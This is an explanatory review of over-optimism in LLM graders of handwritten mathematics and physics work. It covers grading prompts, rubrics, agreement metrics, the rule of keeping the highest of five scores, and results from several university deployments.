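# Over-optimism in LLM graders: credit for expressions that resemble the answer, and how grading prompts and rubrics try to prevent it

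## What an LLM grader does and what over-optimism means

An LLM grader is a large language model that reads a piece of work and returns a score, usually with reasons. Lecturers have tried them on calculus quizzes, physics exams and essays, and researchers use them to grade the output of other language models. Much of their appeal is their low cost. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) paid about five dollars per hundred physics answers for both grades and written feedback.

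Over-optimism is a recurrent fault in which the grader gives credit for a complete solution because some expression in the work resembles the expected answer, although the argument around that expression is incomplete or invalid. The name comes from a classroom report from Brussels, *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* by Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026). Over-marking is the wider term for a tendency to score above the human reference, whatever the cause. Under-marking is a tendency to score below it, which denies students points they earned.

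### What goes in and what comes out

The grader works from a prompt, a block of text that the instructor assembles for each student's response. Chen and Wan's prompt contained the problem, the rubric, some grading rules, and the response. A rubric, also called a grading key or marking scheme, lists what earns or loses points on a problem. Many instructors also include a reference solution, a correct worked solution for comparison. Chen and Wan left this out because two earlier studies had found that it could harm grading on multi-step problems, possibly by making the model less likely to accept other ways of expressing the same correct idea.

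Student work arrives as typed text or as an image. There are two common designs for grading handwriting. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, had a model transcribe each calculus solution into LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and then had a model grade the transcript. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, sent the photograph and the rubric together and asked for transcription and grading in one step. When the stages are separate, the grader receives any transcription error as if the student had written it.

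The grader returns a total, or a mark for each rubric item, with a written justification. Chen and Wan asked for the reasoning first, then a yes or no on each of three items, in a form like {1,0,1}. A language model produces each word from the words before it, so reasoning written before the marks can influence them. The justification also lets a human check which line of the student's work earned which point.

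### Final answers, partial credit and complete arguments

A single score can rest on quite different tasks. One is comparing a final answer with the expected value, and LLM graders can get even this wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark physics answers written by older models. One textbook question asks how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The book's answer is 9.4 yards and the response gave 9.361. The human marker gave it full marks, but all five models, working without a reference solution, gave it zero. Also without a reference solution, all five gave full marks to a response that put the force on the bottom of a swimming pool at about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. When the models were given reference solutions, the number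 of answers that all five gave full marks but the human reference put at zero fell from 13 to 2. The number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12.

Partial credit means points for correct steps in a solution that is incomplete or wrong as a whole. The grader has to find those steps and judge each on its merits, even if the final answer is wrong or missing. This is harder than recognising good work. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) prepared handwritten solutions, some perfect and some containing common student misconceptions. Most models matched the human marks almost exactly on the perfect solutions, but every model did worse on the imperfect ones.

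Judging whether an argument is complete differs from checking each line, because every line can be true while a case is missing or the conclusion does not follow. In the same physics study, the human markers gave zero when a solution forced the correct final value out of flawed steps, a rule that cannot be applied by looking at the value alone. A grader is over-optimistic when it finds something that looks like the answer and treats it as proof that the argument is there too.

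### A constructed example

In this invented example, an exam asks a student for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/(x − 3) as x tends to 3. Substituting x = 3 gives 0/0, which doesn't determine the limit. But the numerator factors as (x − 3)(x + 2), so the fraction equals x + 2 for every x other than 3, and the limit is 5.

The point values below follow a grading key that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues print for a limit of this kind. The student notes the 0/0, factors the numerator correctly, and writes "x + 2 = 5" in the margin, but never cancels anything and ends with "the limit does not exist".

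| Rubric item | Points | In the student's work? | Rubric as written | Over-optimistic grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices 0/0 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Factors the numerator | 4 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Cancels the common factor | 2 | No | 0 | 2 |
| Gives the limit | 2 | No, the conclusion is wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 | 10 |

The over-optimistic grader finds the 5, matches it to the reference solution, and fills in the cancelling step that would have led there. It ignores the student's actual conclusion, which contradicts the reference solution. If the student had written the factored fraction, then "= x + 2", then "so the limit is 5", the answer would have deserved full marks even without the word "cancel". The same symbols earn the points only when the student uses them to reach the conclusion.

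### Errors that look similar

An LLM grader may score an answer higher than a human does for reasons other than over-optimism. Donaldson and colleagues describe an electromagnetism problem in which the student used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1, holding that the wrong number invalidated the rest. The model over-marked because it applied a more generous convention for partial credit, not because it mistook a stray expression for a finished solution. Donaldson and colleagues concede that another human marker might have used different criteria.

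Misreading is harder to separate from over-optimism because it can produce the same inflated score. Levine and colleagues found that models sometimes transcribed text that was not on the page, most often from blurred or rotated photographs, and that this text sometimes resembled the reference solution. Yu and colleagues found that the transcribing model corrected some of the students' mathematical mistakes, in under 2% of samples once the prompt forbade it. In both cases, the grader may correctly grade work that the student did not do. For each disagreement with the human grader, Levine and colleagues read the model's output to see whether the error came from the transcription or from the use of the rubric. They describe accurately transcribed solutions that received full credit despite missing required elements. This error is close to over-optimism, but a grader can also overlook a missing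 element without being misled by an expression that resembles the answer.

A grader should credit an unusual but valid method. For the same limit, a student might notice that the fraction is (f(x) − f(3))/(x − 3) with f(x) = x² − x, so the limit is by definition the derivative of f at 3, which is 2·3 − 1 = 5. This student deserves 10 without factoring or cancelling anything, but a grader that mechanically checks the four rubric items might give 4. Yu and colleagues list penalties for correct methods that the rubric does not mention as one of the two main error patterns outside transcription. Yeadon and colleagues therefore instruct the model in their marking prompt to credit an alternative method if it is clearly correct. Any remedy for over-optimism must still allow credit for valid alternative methods and sound partial work. On a discrete mathematics exam, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for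 Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) reports that the baseline prompt sometimes led to harsh deductions and missed valid partial reasoning.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a human has given n scripts the scores h₁ to hₙ, and a model has given the same scripts the scores m₁ to mₙ. Studies of LLM graders usually report some of the following.

- Signed error is the average of mᵢ − hᵢ. A positive value means over-marking.
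- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |mᵢ − hᵢ|, the size of the gap regardless of direction.
- Correlation (Pearson's r) measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line.
- False credit is a rubric item that the model awards and the human grader does not.

Here are four scripts with invented scores out of 10. Script 3 is the limit problem above.

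| | Human | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Script 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Script 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Script 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Signed error | | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| MAE | | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.85 |

Grader A has a perfect correlation but scores everyone too high. Correlation compares each score with the same grader's average, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Similar errors happen in practice, in either direction. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, 0.74, but marked 41 points too low on average. A high correlation can also hide an error that affects only part of the class. In the study by Donaldson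 and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.1's marks had a correlation of 0.92 with the human marks. But on the line fitted to its scores, work that the human marked at zero gets about 31%, while perfect work gets about full marks.

Grader B has a signed error of zero but is the worst of the three. It gives the weak scripts four points too many and the strong ones four too few, so the errors cancel in the average. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in 761 psychology assignments, where all three models overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the strongest. Among the ten calculus quizzes in Yu and colleagues' table, the one with the signed error closest to zero (−0.05 points) also has the largest MAE (1.06).

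MAE catches both of these problems, but a good average can hide a rare, severe fault. Grader C has the lowest MAE in the table and agrees exactly with the human on three scripts, yet it is the only grader that gave the limit problem full marks. MAE also does not test whether a grader can tell good work from bad, since a grader that scores everything near the middle of a narrow range will never be far off. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 that receive the same five marks in reverse order, which leaves the mean and spread exactly right. They therefore add a rank correlation, which measures only order, and weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones.

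Counting false credit measures over-optimism more directly. On two of the four items in the limit problem, the over-optimistic grader gives credit that the human withholds. Comparing totals can miss such errors completely. A grader that withheld the 4 points for factoring but gave credit for the cancelling and the answer would match the human's total of 6 while getting three of the four items wrong. Chen and Wan graded item by item partly for this reason, since {1,0,1} and {1,1,0} add up to the same score.

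This percentage can understate the problem because Levine and colleagues count false credit as a share of all rubric items, including those the student plainly earned. If a human awards 90 items out of 100 and the model wrongly adds 5 more, the rate is only 5%, but the model has credited half of the 10 items it should have withheld. The rate also doesn't show the cause of the false credit, which may be over-optimism, a misread photograph or general leniency.

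### How far humans agree

All of these measures treat the human score as correct, but human graders disagree with each other. Chen and Wan had two people grade each physics explanation on three yes-or-no items, and the two graders agreed on all three for only 70% to 74% of the answers, depending on the question. Yu and colleagues conclude that much partially correct work has no universally accepted score. When their LLM grader scored an answer at least a point lower than the teaching assistant did, they attributed the difference mainly to transcription errors and the teaching assistant's occasional leniency, so some apparent under-marking by the LLM may be due to generous human grading.

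The measured error also depends on which human score the model is compared with. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, one model's scores on a 35-point exam differed by an average of 1.84 points from the mean of the two human graders' scores, and by 2.35 points from their individual scores. The same model scores look more accurate against the mean because averaging smooths out differences between the graders.

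Yeadon and colleagues found that five experienced markers of short physics essays differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100 and hardly agreed on which essays were better (an average rank correlation of 0.05). After the LLMs had seen sample essays with their marks, their combined score came within 3.16 marks of the human average, closer than the humans came to one another, but its rank correlation with that average was 0.03. The LLMs had learned roughly where marks tend to fall. Because the human markers disagreed so much, it is hard to say what better marking would have looked like.

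Mathematics graded with a detailed rubric leaves much less room for disagreement, but still some. In the constructed example, a lenient marker could argue that "x + 2" in the margin shows that the student had cancelled in their head, and give 8 instead of 6. A two-point difference between model and human on such a script is therefore weak evidence of over-optimism. A score of 10 would be stronger evidence, because no reading of the rubric justifies giving the last two points to a student who concludes that the limit does not exist.

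## The Brussels classroom report and its grading prompt

In the study that named over-optimism, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used an LLM to grade six short tests in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They wanted supervised, handwritten work because AI can now produce convincing take-home assignments and multiple-choice questions show little about how a student reached an answer. Marking handwriting every week takes a lot of staff time, so they had the LLM do the first round of grading.

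Each test lasted ten minutes and had two exercises on the previous week's material. The six tests together could add at most one point to a final exam grade out of 20. These low stakes matter when judging some of the team's choices, especially its decision to keep the highest of several scores.

### From answer sheet to grade

Students wrote their answers in two boxes on a standard sheet. Software cropped each box from the scan, so the model received the mathematics without the student's name or number. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read and graded each cropped image in one step, with the question, a worked solution and a grading key in the prompt. It graded each answer five times, starting afresh each time. The two courses use different languages, but the team used an English solution and key for both because a pilot test showed that the language of these documents hardly affected the scores.

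The software kept the highest of the five scores as a provisional grade and flagged answers whose scores differed substantially. A human grader then received the picture, the scores, any flag and the model's reasons, and either accepted the provisional grade or overruled it.

### Two different faults

One of the team's early grading keys, for a limit, offered "4 points for factoring correctly". GPT-5.1 gave credit whenever any factorisation appeared in the student's work, even one irrelevant to the limit. The constructed example uses the limit of (x² − x − 6)/(x − 3) as x tends to 3. A student who rewrites the numerator as x(x − 1) − 6 has factored x² − x correctly but is no closer to the answer, because nothing in this form cancels with x − 3. A grader that reads the key literally can still award the 4 points, because the key does not specify what the student must factor.

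Vanhoyweghen and colleagues describe over-optimism as a separate fault. It can occur even with a precise key, because the model searches the student's work for an expression that looks correct. A better key can fix the factoring problem but not over-optimism, which requires instructions on how to read the student's work.

It can be hard to tell which fault caused a wrong score. The same key gives "2 points for the final solution" without requiring the student to present that value as the limit. In the constructed example, the student writes "x + 2 = 5" in the margin and then concludes that the limit does not exist. A grader might award the 2 points because it treats the note as a finished solution, or because the number 5 satisfies a loosely worded item. One test would be to tighten the item to "concludes that the limit is 5" and grade the script again. If the points disappear, the wording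 probably caused the error. The 2 points for cancelling are a clearer sign of over-optimism, because the student never cancelled anything.

The team calls both faults recurrent but doesn't count either, and includes no student script that shows over-optimism. The three graded answers in the appendix are synthetic, and the model graded them sensibly. A case report like this one can show that a fault occurs in ordinary teaching, often enough for the people running the system to notice a pattern, but not how common it is. Readers also can't check whether some of the cases were really misread handwriting, because the model transcribed and graded in a single step.

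### Writing a key for a literal reader

The grading key needed more revision than any other part of the system. Over the six tests the team arrived at three principles:

- Break the solution into small, listed steps worth 2 or 3 points out of 10 each.
- State which alternative methods are acceptable, so that the model does not have to work this out for itself.
- Replace vague phrases such as "partial credit" with concrete criteria, and say which deviations cost nothing.

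In one of the synthetic examples, the student has to integrate −cos x + 1/x² + 2. The key gives 3 points for each of the three terms and 1 for the combined answer. The student gets the first two terms wrong but correctly integrates 2 to 2x, so the model gives 3 out of 10, all for that term.

Smaller steps limit how much a single bad judgement can change the score, but they do not by themselves reduce average over-marking. If a grader wrongly awards each item with probability p, a 4-point item adds 4p undeserved points on average, and two 2-point items together add the same. If the errors on the two smaller items are independent, the variance falls from 16p(1 − p) to 8p(1 − p), so large errors become rarer. The average falls only if the narrower wording also lowers p.

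The team notes that its principles match earlier advice in *AI-assisted Automated Short Answer Grading of Handwritten University Level Mathematics Exams* (Liu, Chatain and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to grade a mock exam at ETH Zurich. In one example, a student lost points because a rubric item was vague. The question asked for all roots of x³ − x² + 4x − 4, which are 1, 2i and −2i, and the item read "x = 1 is a zero of the given polynomial". The student answered 1, 4i and −4i and should have earned this item, but GPT-4 tried to work out the other roots itself, got them wrong, and marked the item incorrect. When the researchers rewrote the item to disregard complex solutions for the time being, GPT-4 gave the credit. However, splitting rules into finer items did not improve average accuracy in the same study.

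### The prompt, clause by clause

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues built their prompt in stages to keep the model close to the solution and the grading key. The table paraphrases the prompt's instructions and shows how they apply to the constructed example, which earns 6 points under the key but 10 from an over-optimistic grader.

| Instruction | Error it targets | Effect on the limit script |
|---|---|---|
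| Give 0 if the student is solving a different question | Credit for an answer to the wrong exercise | None |
| Work over the real numbers; do not penalise missing complex solutions | Under-marking against a solution that goes beyond the course | None |
| Credit intermediate steps only if the student wrote them | Steps that the grader fills in | No points for cancelling |
| Do not infer non-trivial reasoning from a correct final answer | Working backwards from the answer to a method | None, since the student's conclusion is wrong |
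| Give 0 for a criterion when evidence is missing | Guessed or hallucinated work | No points for cancelling; unclear for the value 5 |
| Credit only valid, supported steps, and no reasoning that would not imply the next result | Correct-looking expressions that do not support the argument | No points for the limit |

The rule against working backwards matters more for a student who writes only "5". An over-optimistic grader might give 10 points by assuming that the student noticed the 0/0, factored and cancelled. Under the prompt, that answer earns only the 2 points for the final solution. The rule has an exception for "trivial algebraic simplifications", which protects a student who writes the factored fraction and then "= 5" without showing the cancelling. But the key assigns 2 points to cancelling, so the model has to decide whether that step is trivial.

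Requiring evidence is only a partial defence against over-optimism. It should stop a grader from inventing a line, but over-optimism often starts with something the student did write. For example, a grader can quote "x + 2 = 5" as evidence for the limit while ignoring the student's actual conclusion.

The last instruction, which the team describes as its countermeasure to over-optimism, addresses this directly. The margin note does not support the conclusion that the limit does not exist, so it should earn nothing. But a grader that applies the instruction too literally would also take away points the student earned. The factorisation is correct, but neither it nor the observation that substitution gives 0/0 implies that the limit does not exist. A grader that credits only steps that imply the student's next claim would therefore give 0 instead of 6. The words "valid, supported steps" and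 the key both support a score of 6, but the prompt does not include a rule for resolving the conflict. The risk is realistic because the team found that LLMs tend to follow instructions very literally.

The team did not test the prompt with and without any of these clauses. It also revised the grading keys along the way, so even a clear improvement between tests could not be traced to one change. The team writes that the prompt instructs the model to follow the student's logic step by step, but the printed version has no such sentence, though its last instruction comes close.

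The team could test the last instruction directly by grading the same images with and without it and counting the false credit each time. It would also need to count the items that a human credits and the model doesn't, since an instruction can reduce false credit simply by making the grader harsher.

### Agreement with human graders

The team measured how well the finished system agreed with people. Six experienced graders marked answers to six questions from three of the tests, with two graders on each question. They marked the answers in sets of 30, sometimes unassisted and sometimes with the model's provisional score and reasons. Before the timed grading, each grader practised on 15 other answers to the same type of question.

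The main measure was quadratically weighted kappa, which is one minus a ratio. The top of the ratio is the average squared gap between two graders' scores on the same answers, and the bottom is the average squared gap that random pairing of those scores would give. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the first value for the model uses the median of its five scores, and the value in brackets uses the highest.

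| Question | Two unassisted humans | Model and first assisted human | Model and second assisted human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, Q2A | 0.71 | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.50 (0.43) |
| Test 3, Q2B | 0.70 | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.87 (0.85) |
| Test 4, Q1 | 0.96 | 0.87 (0.94) | 0.91 (0.91) |
| Test 4, Q2A | 0.89 | 0.89 (0.85) | 0.87 (0.86) |
| Test 5, Q1 | 0.84 | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.89 (0.93) |
| Test 5, Q2A | 0.82 | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.90 (0.88) |

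The paper's caption and running text differ on which values belong to the median. The table uses the caption's version, which is consistent with the team's remark that the median usually agreed slightly better with the graders. In that version, the median agreed better in nine of the twelve comparisons.

GPT-5.1 agreed with the assisted graders about as well as unassisted graders agreed with each other, and sometimes better. But the assisted graders had already seen the model's score, which probably pulled their own marks towards it, an anchoring effect that the team recognises. The marks that people gave unassisted allow a fairer comparison. The median gap between those marks and the model's was one point out of 10, the same as between two human graders.

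Agreement was lowest on question 2A of the third test because both human graders applied a grading step that the key did not mention.

The more worrying errors are the largest ones. In about 3% of comparisons, the model's grade differed from a human's by more than any two human grades differed from each other. The team attributes the large outliers to hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions, but does not say how many had each cause. Some may be cases of over-optimism, but the 3% figure does not measure how often it happens. It would also miss smaller mistakes, such as 2 unearned points for cancelling.

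### How much time the system saved

LLM assistance cut grading time by about 23% according to the abstract, but by 16% according to the introduction. The larger figure comes from the timing study, in which the team divided assisted time by unassisted time for each of twelve grader-question pairs. The geometric mean of these ratios was 0.767, a saving of 23.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be very small.

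The introduction does not explain the 16% figure, which does not match the published times. Those times add up to about 194 minutes unassisted and 155 minutes assisted, a saving of 20% in total time. The 16% may be left over from an earlier analysis.

The published times give a geometric-mean reduction in grading time of about 6% in the first of the study's two rounds and 37% in the second. Two graders were slower with the model's help in the first round. The team attributes the overall gain to the system rather than to practice, but practice with the new format may have helped. Because the two rounds used different questions, the data cannot separate the two explanations.

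The study also timed only the grading. Preparing the solutions, revising the keys, scanning the sheets and checking student numbers by hand took extra time. In a course with several hundred students, that work is spread over many scripts, but a small class might save no time. On the other hand, the unassisted graders worked from scans and typed into a prepared spreadsheet, which made them faster than graders working on paper.

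### Keeping the highest of five scores

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues kept the highest score to protect students from accidental under-marking, which they consider more harmful than an occasional score that is too high. They acknowledge that the highest score can be an outlier. Keeping it also makes any over-optimism in the grading worse.

Suppose each run over-credits an answer with probability p, independently of the others. All five runs avoid the error with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the highest score is too high with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. At p = 0.1, this is about 0.41. The median is too high only if at least three of the five runs make the error.

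| Chance of over-credit in one run | Highest of five too high | Median of five too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The same calculation shows why the rule is appealing. If each run wrongly withholds credit with probability 0.1, the highest score is too low only when all five runs make this mistake, which happens once in 100,000 answers.

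Real runs are not independent, because the same model grades the same picture with the same key. A margin note that misleads it once is likely to mislead it again. Suppose that a tenth of the answers mislead the model every time and the rest never do. A single run, the highest score and the median then all over-credit 10% of answers. In a less extreme case, a fifth of the answers mislead the model half the time. A single run is still wrong on 10% of answers, but the highest score is wrong on 19% and the median on 10%. Shared errors make the highest score less harmful than it would be with independent runs, but they also make the median less useful as a remedy.

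Evidence from other grading tasks suggests that repeated runs of a model share much of their error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Differences in the models' overall harshness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and further differences in how they scored particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Differences between runs of the same model on the same essay accounted for only 7.8%. On these figures, about four-fifths of the variance in a model's departures from the panel average carries over from one run to the next. Averaging repeated runs can reduce only the remainder. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) reports the same limitation for answers about music, where taking the median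 of several runs did not correct the harshness of one prompting method or the leniency of another.

Even different models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for this panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If five runs of one model had a correlation of 0.8, as the essay data roughly suggest, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. The correlation may be different for handwritten mathematics, but five runs almost certainly provide much less information than five independent opinions.

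Shared errors also make the spread of scores a less reliable sign of grading mistakes. Liu and colleagues transcribed each page of their exam five times and graded each transcription five times, giving 25 scores. They trusted a grade when the scores clustered closely around one possible mark. On the problems with enough correct answers to analyse, this rule accepted a wrong grade in about a quarter of cases. The Brussels team similarly found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real grading errors. GPT-5.1 is much newer than the GPT-4 used for that exam, but if it gives the same wrong score five times, the spread is still zero.

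Systems that check mathematical proofs often use the opposite rule, because accepting a flawed proof is usually the worse mistake. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any run finds an error. In their tests, majority voting over repeated runs barely helped, while the pessimistic rule improved steadily as they added runs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and notes its drawback. Extra runs can only add reported errors, so the system catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more sound ones. Applied to student grading, the rule would keep the lowest of five scores, so a single harsh run would lower the grade.

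In the Brussels data, using the highest score instead of the median moved grades further outside the range of the two human scores, mostly upwards. When the highest score exceeded both human scores, it was 1.7 to 3.4 points above them on average, depending on the test and on whether the graders had seen the model's score. The human check can catch some of these cases, because a grader who sees scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 10 has good reason to doubt the 10. But if the model wrongly gives 10 all five times, the grader can only find the mistake by reading the student's work.

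## What course deployments found on real student work

The Brussels team described over-optimism but did not count how often it occurred. Teams at other universities have compared thousands of marks and found errors in both directions. At the University of California, Irvine, a model marked calculus quizzes lower than the teaching assistants did. At ETH Zurich, a newer model marked a calculus exam slightly higher. Over-marking is common in these studies but not universal, and the averages from Irvine and Zurich don't show whether over-optimism occurred.

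### Which way the errors run

Yu and colleagues ran the Irvine trial over three terms and took their measurements from spring 2025, when the two courses had nearly 800 students. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did most of the grading, but its scores were for information only, and the teaching assistants' scores counted toward grades. Across 3,945 free-response answers, worth a few points each, the model's scores averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants'. Its average was lower on nine of the ten quizzes and 0.23 points higher on the other. In a survey of 301 students, about 60% called the feedback mostly or very accurate, and strict partial credit was among the most common complaints.

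In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025), GPT-5 graded the handwritten part of a first-year ETH exam for biology, chemistry and health science students, using the same rubric as the teaching assistants. On 342 exams, GPT-5 gave an average of 7.89 points and the teaching assistants gave 7.35.

The line fitted to these scores is roughly: model score = 0.92 × human score + 1.12. On this line, an exam that the teaching assistants mark at zero gets about one point from GPT-5, and the two scores are equal at 14 points. Two equally strict graders who disagree at random would produce a similar slope, so the line isn't evidence that GPT-5 is especially generous to weak work. The exams with the lowest human scores include some that the human marked too harshly, and any second grader will tend to score those higher.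 The correlation here is about 0.92 (the square root of the reported R² of 0.85), the same as the slope, so the two sets of scores have the same spread and random disagreement is enough to explain the slope. GPT-5's scores are still about half a point higher on average.

Fractional points are one possible source of that half-point excess. GPT-5 gave them in 8% of its decisions, or about 1.4 times per exam, while the teaching assistants gave only whole points. If the teaching assistants gave nothing for most of those items, the fractions alone could account for the excess. GPT-5 also gave too little credit for some work. It was generally unable to award follow-up points, which are credit for correct steps that build on an earlier mistake, and it could miss work written on the wrong page.

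At the University of Illinois, Levine and colleagues compared LLM grading on individual rubric items, instead of totals, with instructors' marks as the reference. They used 600 student solutions to five questions from a numerical methods course and a dynamics course. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the instructors on 95% of items. When it was wrong, it gave unearned credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld earned credit. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 made the two errors about equally often.

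Most of Gemini's bias toward false credit comes from one exam question, which asked for the projection of one vector onto another. Judging by the published percentages, that question produced about 70% of Gemini's false credit, and on the other four questions combined the two kinds of error were about equally common. The 2.5-to-1 ratio is therefore a poor guide to how Gemini would grade in another course.

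Donaldson and colleagues wrote the handwritten physics scripts in their study themselves, rather than using coursework. The models tended to over-mark the flawed scripts slightly, most noticeably where the human mark was low. On typed solutions, the models from 2024 and early 2025 over-marked almost everything, while newer ones sometimes under-marked. DeepSeek-V3.2's marks were about 31 percentage points below the human marker's on two questions. Differences between the models may explain only part of this change, because the older ones had to grade three solutions at once and the newer ones graded each separately.

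| Study | Work graded | Model | Reference marks | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 3,945 answers from calculus quizzes | Mainly GPT-4.1-mini | Teaching assistants | 0.40 points too low per answer |
| Kortemeyer and colleagues | 342 calculus exams | GPT-5 | Teaching assistants | 0.54 points too high per exam |
| Levine and colleagues | 600 solutions to five questions | Gemini 3 Flash | Instructors | 2.5 false credits for each credit wrongly withheld |
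| Levine and colleagues | The same 600 solutions | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 | Instructors | Nearly even |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Flawed physics scripts written by the researchers | Several, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro | The researchers' own marking | Slightly too high |

### Over-marking inside a low average

In the Irvine results, the model marked lower than the teaching assistants on average, but roughly a fifth of the disagreement, measured in points, was over-marking. Let P be the total number of points by which the model exceeded the teaching assistants, and N the total by which it fell short. From the published results for each quiz, the signed errors (P − N) add up to about −1,610 and the absolute errors (P + N) to about 2,770, so P is about 580 and N about 2,190.

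More than twenty graduate students, undergraduates and advanced high school students checked 3,851 of the model's evaluations, using the model's own rubrics. They judged 79.79% of the evaluations fully correct, 9.55% acceptable and 10.67% incorrect. Apart from transcription failures and the penalties for valid methods that the rubrics didn't list, the main error pattern Yu and colleagues found was undue leniency toward what they call "rubric-shaped explanations", which go through the familiar steps with incorrect reasoning.

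This leniency is similar to over-optimism, except that the outline of a whole method misleads the grader, not a single expression. One Irvine student had to decide whether the series with terms (−1)ⁿ/√n converges. The student took the terms without their signs, correctly noted that the series of 1/√n diverges, cited the alternating series rule, and concluded that the original series diverges too. The rule actually shows that it converges. The answer names the right test and follows the right sequence of steps but reaches the wrong conclusion. The paper uses this answer to illustrate transcription and does not give its score, so it only shows what work can look like when it follows a rubric's outline but is wrong. The paper also gives no count of how many incorrect evaluations were too lenient.

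The model's scores were lower than the teaching assistants', but this gap largely disappeared when the model was compared with the reviewers. The differences between the reviewers' scores and the model's were centred on zero and roughly symmetric. The teaching assistants may have been generous, or the reviewers may have drifted towards the model's scores because their task was to check its output. When two reviewers graded the same 171 answers, they gave the same score to only about 45% of them.

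In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) tested GPT-4 on the work of 252 students. On one student's answer to a 15-point problem, the model's total averaged 11.5 points over ten runs, the same as the teaching assistants' total. But the totals matched because errors on individual items had cancelled out. The model had given an average of 2.7 points for five items on which the teaching assistants gave nothing, and had withheld almost as much on other items. Across the class, the model's totals also agreed with the teaching assistants' better than its scores on individual items did.

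The team described GPT-4 as more lenient than the teaching assistants, even though the prompts called for strict grading. Yet it passed only about half of the students the teaching assistants passed, partly because the software could not read some of the handwriting. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a lenient grader can still produce low scores if the software can't read students' work.

### Transcription that repairs or invents work

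A model can also raise a student's score before grading starts, by correcting a mistake as it transcribes the work. In the Irvine system, GPT-4.1-mini first transcribes the handwriting and then grades the transcript. One quiz question, similar to the constructed example, asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from the right. A student factored and cancelled correctly, then wrote "3 + 2 = 6". Yu and colleagues had the model transcribe this page three times without telling it to leave mistakes alone, and once it changed the line to "3 + 2 = 5".

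Since 5 is the correct limit, even a careful grader would then give the student full marks for this step. Its reasons would also look sound, because they would cite the 5. Only someone who compared the transcript with the page would notice the error.

Telling the model not to correct mistakes solved the problem on this page, but not everywhere. In another answer, a student summing terms of the form 2ⁿ⁻¹/3ⁿ⁺³ wrote the exponent in one denominator as 4 − 1. The model transcribed it as 4 + 3, as the formula requires.

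These repairs come from using context to interpret messy writing, which usually helps students. The Irvine team preferred GPT-4.1-mini to Mathpix, a more literal commercial transcription tool, for this reason. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of the model's transcriptions were good enough for grading, compared with 55% of Mathpix's. In one case, the model added brackets that a student had left out around the fraction in (2/3)ⁿ. The team considered this transcription almost perfect because it captured what the student meant, while the student lost a point with Mathpix's literal version of the same page. But inferring what a student meant can also lead a model to replace a wrong sum with the correct one.

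The team included the question in the transcription prompt because this improved accuracy, but it also gave GPT-4.1-mini everything it needed to solve the problem. When an answer box was blank or nearly blank, the model sometimes wrote a full solution. The team reduced this by printing "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes and by telling the model to identify the text in the image and convert it into LaTeX.

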